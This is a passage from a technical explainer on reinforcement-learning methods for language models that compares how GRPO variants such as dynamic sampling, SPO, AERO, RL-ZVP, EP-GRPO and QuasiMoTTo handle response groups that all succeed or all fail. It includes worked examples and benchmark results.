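| 1% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 1.83 times | 12.9 times |
| 10% | 57.0% | 34.7% | 1.83 times | 1.76 times |
| 50% | 99.2% | 60.5% | 1.83 times | 1.01 times |

Let $P_i$ be the chance that prompt $i$ produces a mixed group, and $g_i$ the average update from its mixed groups. In ordinary GRPO, the prompt contributes $P_i\,g_i$ on average, because its unanimous groups add nothing. If the program replaces those groups with groups from fresh prompts, the average contribution becomes $P_i\,g_i/\bar P$, where $\bar P$ is the average of $P_i$ over the training set, here 0.546. This multiplies every prompt's contribution by 1/0.546 = 1.83, so the average update is larger but points in the same direction.

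After filtering, prompts of medium difficulty take up more of the batch, and Xiong and colleagues criticise DAPO for biasing training towards them. Ordinary GRPO has the same bias, since the other prompts rarely produce an update.

Resampling the same prompt until its group is mixed does change the balance between prompts. Each prompt then contributes $g_i$ whenever the program selects it, so its weight grows by a factor of $1/P_i$, which is largest for prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. At a success rate of 1%, getting one mixed group of eight takes about 104 responses on average.

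Prediction can shift the balance the other way. If GRESO skips a 1% prompt on seven out of eight visits, that prompt contributes an eighth as much as it otherwise would. This saves responses, since most of those visits would have failed, but also misses the occasional success.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling also changes the balance between correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt. They compare a response's average advantage before and after filtering, and find that filtering multiplies it by

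$$\alpha^+ = \frac{1}{1-p^{G-1}} \quad \text{if correct,} \qquad \alpha^- = \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}} \quad \text{if incorrect}$$

With groups of eight and a success rate of 10%, $\alpha^+$ is about 1.00 and $\alpha^-$ is 1.92. They conclude that on hard prompts the model learns mainly to avoid its observed mistakes and makes too little use of its rare successes.

The formulas are correct, but they give averages per response and don't account for how many responses remain. On this prompt, the filter removes 48% of the incorrect responses and almost none of the correct ones. The average penalty per incorrect response rises because the discarded responses had zero advantage. Total rewards and total penalties both grow by a factor of $1/P_i = 1.76$, and they still cancel exactly in every mixed group.

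As a remedy, Gan and colleagues double the advantages of correct responses in groups where fewer than half are correct. This raised average accuracy by about 5 percentage points over the best alternative on both models they tested. The result supports giving rare successes more weight, but it does not show that dynamic sampling caused an imbalance.

### Failed prompts and missing answers

If a model solves a prompt once in a thousand tries and every attempt in its group fails, dynamic sampling does not retry the prompt until the next pass through the data. The model's chance of solving it will be the same then, unless training on other prompts has improved it.

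Filtering does not help find missing answers within a prompt. Most groups of eight from the four-answer policy are mixed but contain no D, so they pass the filter. Filtering raises the share of groups containing D from 7.7% to 8.1%, but only by discarding groups without D, and the model has to generate about 5% more responses to replace them.

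## Other ways to learn from a group that agrees

Dynamic sampling discards every response in a unanimous group, although those responses took as much compute to generate as any others. Other methods keep them and add a baseline from outside the group, a second way of rating the responses, or a response with the opposite reward. Changing how the model samples can also reduce the number of groups that agree.

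Most of these methods reinforce or penalise only the actions the policy sampled. They can compute an update from the group A, A, A, A, but that update contains no evidence about D. To get that evidence sooner, a method has to add D to the group without waiting for the policy to sample it.

### A baseline from outside the group

Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), which Xu and Ding propose, does without groups. The model writes one response per prompt, and the baseline is a running estimate of the policy's success rate on that prompt. The program keeps two counts for each prompt, $s$ for successes and $f$ for failures. A response with reward $r$ has the advantage

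$$\mathrm{Adv} = r - \frac{s}{s+f}$$

and the program then updates the counts:

$$s \leftarrow m\,s + r, \qquad f \leftarrow m\,f + (1-r)$$

The factor $m$ shrinks the old counts so that recent results matter more. It ranges from 0.96, if the policy has barely changed since its last response to the prompt, down to 0.875 after a large change.

Before training, the model answers each prompt eight times to set the first estimate. Suppose two of its eight answers to the four-answer prompt are correct, so $s = 2$ and $f = 6$. If the first response in training is A, its advantage is −0.25, and with $m = 0.875$ the estimate falls to 0.219. Eight failures in a row would bring it down to 0.086, so the penalties fade, as they do with PPO's critic. If all eight initial answers are wrong, the estimate starts at 0. Further failures then have an advantage of zero, and the first success has an advantage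 of 1. (SPO goes on to standardise advantages across the whole batch, which can turn a zero into a small reward or penalty.)

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with access to a Python interpreter, on 2,048 responses at a time. GRPO used eight responses to each of 256 prompts, and SPO used one response to each of 2,048 prompts. During the GRPO run, the share of responses in unanimous groups rose from about 60% to over 80%. Averaged over five sets of competition problems, a single response was correct 56.0% of the time with SPO and 55.7% with GRPO. The gap was wider for the most common answer among 32 responses, which was correct 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO.

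SPO also chooses its prompts differently, which may explain part of this gap. It draws prompts with an estimated success rate of 50% eleven times as often as those with an estimated rate of 0, so prompts the model always fails get far fewer attempts. Generating the eight initial responses per prompt takes extra computation, but without them training was unstable early on and ended at a lower accuracy.

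Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, keep the groups and change the baseline only for unanimous ones. Their method, AERO, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. If $c$ of $n$ responses are correct, the baseline is

$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

The baseline can be the mean of a Bayesian estimate of the prompt's success rate that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. After eight failures the baseline is 0.1, so each failure has an advantage of −0.1 before any rescaling. After eight successes it is 0.9, and each success has an advantage of +0.1. The baseline uses only the current group, so if every response to a prompt fails, the responses get the same penalty on every visit.

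AERO also makes extra attempts at prompts whose first eight responses all fail, and it drops many responses before the update, keeping about 4.6 per prompt out of a budget of 16. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy | Minutes per step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.0% | 34.3 |
| DAPO | 34.1% | 26.1 |
| Removing unanimous groups only | 32.9% | 26.8 |
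| AERO | 34.5% | 19.1 |

AERO was clearly faster, mainly because it updated on fewer responses. Its accuracy is harder to interpret. AERO beat plain filtering by 1.6 points, but DAPO, which also filters, came within half a point of AERO, and that difference was not statistically significant. In a separate test with smaller batches, Zhang and colleagues added only the Bayesian baseline to GRPO. Accuracy rose from 31.8% to 32.2%, so the baseline probably accounts for little of AERO's benefit.

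### What a penalty for failure adds

Penalising a group in which every answer is wrong carries some information. If $p$ is the policy's success probability on a prompt, the average score of a wrong answer is $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. Penalising wrong answers therefore raises the success probability on average, but individual penalties can be mostly noise.

Suppose D is the only correct answer, the baseline is 0.1 and the step size is 1. D's logit rises by 0.001 whenever the model samples a wrong answer. The same update lowers the sampled answer's logit by 0.04 for A, 0.07 for B or 0.09 for C, and raises the logits of the other two wrong answers. These larger movements nearly cancel over many samples, leaving average changes of less than 0.001. As D becomes rarer, its gain per update shrinks, while the noise from the other logits' movements stays about the same size. This noise also affects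 other prompts through shared parameters.

An adaptive baseline such as SPO's limits the damage because its penalties shrink with repeated failure, while a fixed penalty has no such limit. Qi, Zhou and colleagues found that penalties can also destabilise a training run.

### Advantages from the model's own uncertainty

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, take the sign of the advantage from the reward and its size from the model's uncertainty. Their method, RL-ZVP, treats mixed groups as GRPO does. In a unanimous group, it gives token $t$ the advantage

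$$\mathrm{Adv}_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if every response is correct} \\ -\alpha\,(H_{\max} - H_t) & \text{if every response is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's distribution at that position, $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the response, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, usually 0.1. Take a response of three tokens with entropies of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.5. In an all-correct group their advantages are +0.01, +0.20 and +0.05. In an all-wrong group they are −0.19, 0 and −0.15.

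The rewards in a unanimous group contain no evidence about which tokens mattered. RL-ZVP instead assumes that uncertain tokens are the important decisions, so it reinforces them strongly after success and penalises them less after failure. After success, the largest updates therefore fall where the model had real alternatives. If B and D begin with different tokens and the group contains only B, the update favours B's first token over D's, although both lead to a correct answer. Entropy did fall during training with RL-ZVP, while responses grew longer.

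When the whole group fails, RL-ZVP gives the largest penalties to tokens the model was confident about, where they have little effect. The softmax factor $1-\pi(a)$ shrinks the update, so a token with a probability of 0.999 and an advantage of −0.19 has its logit lowered by only 0.00019 times the step size. He, Wu and colleagues found that penalising uncertain positions worked better than penalising confident ones.

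The reported gains are nonetheless large. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The dynamic-sampling runs took as many gradient steps as the RL-ZVP runs but used three to five times as many responses.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| GRPO with dynamic sampling | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 55.1% |

At the start of the 8-billion-parameter run, the model solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch, so nearly all of RL-ZVP's extra updates were penalties. Its accuracy still rose smoothly, while GRPO's fell sharply in the first 200 gradient steps before recovering. Penalising failed groups therefore does not necessarily destabilise training.

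The benefit appears only in a narrow range of settings. On three benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 49.9% with $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 46.8% for GRPO. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the gain disappeared, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ accuracy fell to 45.8%, which Le and colleagues attribute to unstable, oversized updates. Replacing the entropy formula with a plain +1 or −1 also removed nearly all the gain. The team concludes that entropy scaling is essential, but ±1 is several times larger than most of RL-ZVP's advantages. A constant of ±0.1 would have tested more fairly whether the gain depends on entropy or only on the size of the update.

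Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, use a different property, how far each token's probability has moved from a reference model. Let $\ell_t = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a sampled token, and let $d$ be +1 in an all-correct group and −1 in an all-wrong one. The advantage in a unanimous group is

$$\mathrm{Adv}_t = 0.2 \times \frac{d\,\ell_t - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

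with the mean and standard deviation taken over tokens at a similar stage of the group's responses. Suppose two such tokens have $\ell = +0.3$ and $\ell = -0.1$. Their advantages are +0.2 and −0.2 if the responses are correct, and −0.2 and +0.2 if they are wrong.

Because it subtracts the mean, EP-GRPO penalises some tokens even when every response is correct and reinforces some even when every response is wrong. It strengthens the changes that earlier training made when the responses are correct and reverses them when the responses are wrong, whether or not those changes affected the answer. With groups of eight responses, average accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 27.1% to 30.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one. EP-GRPO also changes the advantages in mixed groups, so these gains do not isolate the effect of learning from unanimous groups.

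### Adding failures to a group of successes

When all eight responses to a prompt are correct, *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds wrong ones for comparison. It generates them by instructing the policy to solve the problem as a student with one subtle misconception would. The training group then contains six correct responses and two deliberately wrong ones. GRPO's formula gives each correct response an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

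They tested this on 4,300 problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. On eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 28.9 with GRPO and 31.5 with the new method, while Qwen3-4B averaged 38.7 and 41.2. Over three repeated runs, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 29.4 with GRPO and 32.0 with the new method, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 0.7 points.

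The wrong responses need faulty reasoning throughout, as well as a wrong final answer. When Yang and colleagues used correct responses with only the final answer changed, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell to 33.4, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 27.4% to 4.0%. Nearly all the tokens in such a response are part of sound reasoning, and the update penalises them all.

They also tried adding rewards of 0 to the group that didn't belong to any response. With $k$ such rewards, the baseline for eight correct responses becomes $8/(8+k)$, so every response gets the same positive advantage. For $k = 1$ the baseline is 0.89, almost the same as AERO's 0.9. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.6 with $k = 1$ and 32.9 with $k = 2$, both below GRPO's 38.7. However, $k = 3$ helped the smaller model. Reinforcing every success can evidently do harm when nearly all the training problems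 are already solved, though it might do less harm in a run with many mixed groups.

Deliberate failures give the group wrong answers to contrast with the right ones, and they bring in responses that the policy would rarely write when given the plain prompt. But the update penalises these responses and reinforces only correct ones that the policy had already sampled, so it can still make a rare correct answer less likely. Suppose B and D are both correct, and the model gives B 98% of the time, D 1%, and A and C 0.5% each. If the group has six Bs and two deliberate Cs, one GRPO step with a step size of 0.1 lowers D's probability from 1% to 0.96%.

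### Adding a correct answer to a group of failures

For an all-wrong group, the missing contrast is a correct answer. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EmoGavel*, supply one in a task with only two options. A model receives a video clip with two descriptions of a person's emotions and picks the better one. If all four responses in a group are wrong, the program adds the correct choice $y^*$ to the group. The added answer gets an advantage of $+u$ and each wrong response gets $-u$, where

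$$u = 1 - \pi_\theta(y^*)$$

If the model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.1, then $u = 0.9$. With a step size of 1 and before averaging, each penalty on the wrong choice raises the correct choice's logit by 0.09, so the four penalties together raise it by 0.36. The one supplied answer raises it by 0.81.

In the full system, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, adding these answers raised the main accuracy measure from 78.9% to 79.8% on ordinary pairs, and from 85.6% to 88.2% on pairs in which one description contained a planted error. This setting is unusually favourable because there are two options, so ruling out one identifies the other, and the label is a complete response. A mathematics problem has many wrong answers, and adding a bare "77" to the group would teach the model to guess without working through the problem. A reasoning model needs a full demonstration, or a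 hint that helps it write a correct solution itself.

### Correcting for where a response came from

REINFORCE's average is correct only if the policy sampled the responses with its own probabilities. Suppose a different distribution $\mu$ produced them, such as another model or the same model with a hint in its prompt. To recover the original average, the program has to multiply each response's contribution by

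$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

This is called importance weighting, or an off-policy correction. If a hint raises D's probability from 1% to 50%, D's weight is 0.01/0.50 = 0.02. The model samples D fifty times as often, but each sample counts a fiftieth as much, so D's average gain from its own samples stays at 0.0099. With the hint, evidence about D arrives sooner and more steadily, but D's logit rises at the same average rate.

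Without the correction, D would gain fifty times as much from its own samples. This is why supplied answers can speed up learning so much, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the original objective and becomes more like supervised fine-tuning. A hinted response may also contain steps that make sense only with the hint, and training would teach the model to write those steps even when it has no hint.

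A fixed demonstration has the same trade-off. If the program always adds D to the group, then $\mu(D) = 1$ and D's weight is 0.01. In the group A, A, A, D, the correction shrinks D's advantage from +1.73 to +0.017, while the three penalties on A stay at −0.58. The demonstration's main effect is then to penalise A by comparison with D.

For long responses, the correction becomes unstable because the weight of a whole response is the product of its token ratios. A thousand tokens with ratios of 0.99 give a weight of 0.00004. Applying each token's ratio separately keeps the weights moderate but makes the correction only approximate. GRPO already multiplies each token by a probability ratio, but this helps only if the denominator is the probability with which the token was sampled. If the program calculates both probabilities without the hint, the ratio starts at 1 and doesn't correct for the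 hint.

Clipping causes a further problem for deliberate failures. Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 0.1% under the plain prompt and 50% under the instruction to make a mistake. Its corrected ratio is 0.002 and its advantage is negative, so PPO's clipping rule sets its gradient to zero. A strict correction would therefore remove much of the contrast that *Save Your Saturated Data* adds. The published descriptions of that method and EmoGavel don't include such a correction.

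Using part of a correct solution as a hint avoids much of the problem. The program can give the model the first half, let it write the rest, and update only on the part it wrote. The policy sampled those tokens in the same context used for the update, so they need no importance weight. However, the model learns to continue from a point it might never reach unaided, and the update doesn't directly train it to write the first half.

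### Spreading the samples out

*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reduces repetition within each group without altering the responses or rewards. Sampling from a policy is like picking a point uniformly at random on a line of length 1, divided into sections whose lengths are the answers' probabilities. In the four-answer example, A covers 0 to 0.60, B 0.60 to 0.90, C 0.90 to 0.99 and D the rest. Ordinary sampling picks each point independently. QuasiMoTTo's "lattice" version picks one point at random and spaces the others evenly from it, wrapping round at the end of the line.

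With groups of four, the points are 0.25 apart. A's section is 0.60 long and B's is 0.30, so every group contains at least two As and at least one B. No group is unanimous, whereas 24% of groups are under independent sampling. For responses with more than one token, the first token's probabilities divide the line, the second token's probabilities divide the chosen section, and so on. Each response on its own still has exactly the probability that the policy gives it.

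This last property limits how much the method can help with rare answers. D still makes up 1% of all samples, and its chance of appearing in a group of four rises only from 3.94% to 4%. Li and colleagues prove that any sampler with this property solves a problem within $k$ attempts with probability at most $\min(1, kp)$, where $p$ is the success rate of one attempt. The table compares this limit with independent sampling for groups of eight.

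| Success rate | At least one success, independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.797% | 0.800% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 40.0% |
| 12.5% | 65.6% | 100% |

The benefit is greatest when the policy succeeds about once per group. Li and colleagues tested QuasiMoTTo under these conditions, training a 0.8-billion-parameter model on mazes and Sudoku puzzles with groups of eight. They kept only problems that the initial model solved at least once in 32 attempts but no more than 12.5% of the time. The method reduced the share of unanimous groups and reached the same pass@1 as independent sampling in half as many training steps. Both tasks have short responses in a compact notation. In long mathematical arguments, differently worded responses may contain the same solution, so spreading out the wording might help less.

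Linking the samples also biases GRPO's baseline, because the other rewards in the group depend on which response the model drew. In the four-answer example with groups of four, independent samples give every answer an average leave-one-out baseline of 0.31. With evenly spaced samples, the average is 0.12 when the response is B and 0.33 when it is D, so B gets a larger advantage even though both answers are correct. Li and colleagues considered an importance-weighting correction, but it fails for the lattice because some pairs of responses can never occur together. A looser version, which draws one random point from each of eight equal sections, covers the line less evenly but did better in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suggest that it did better because it is less biased.
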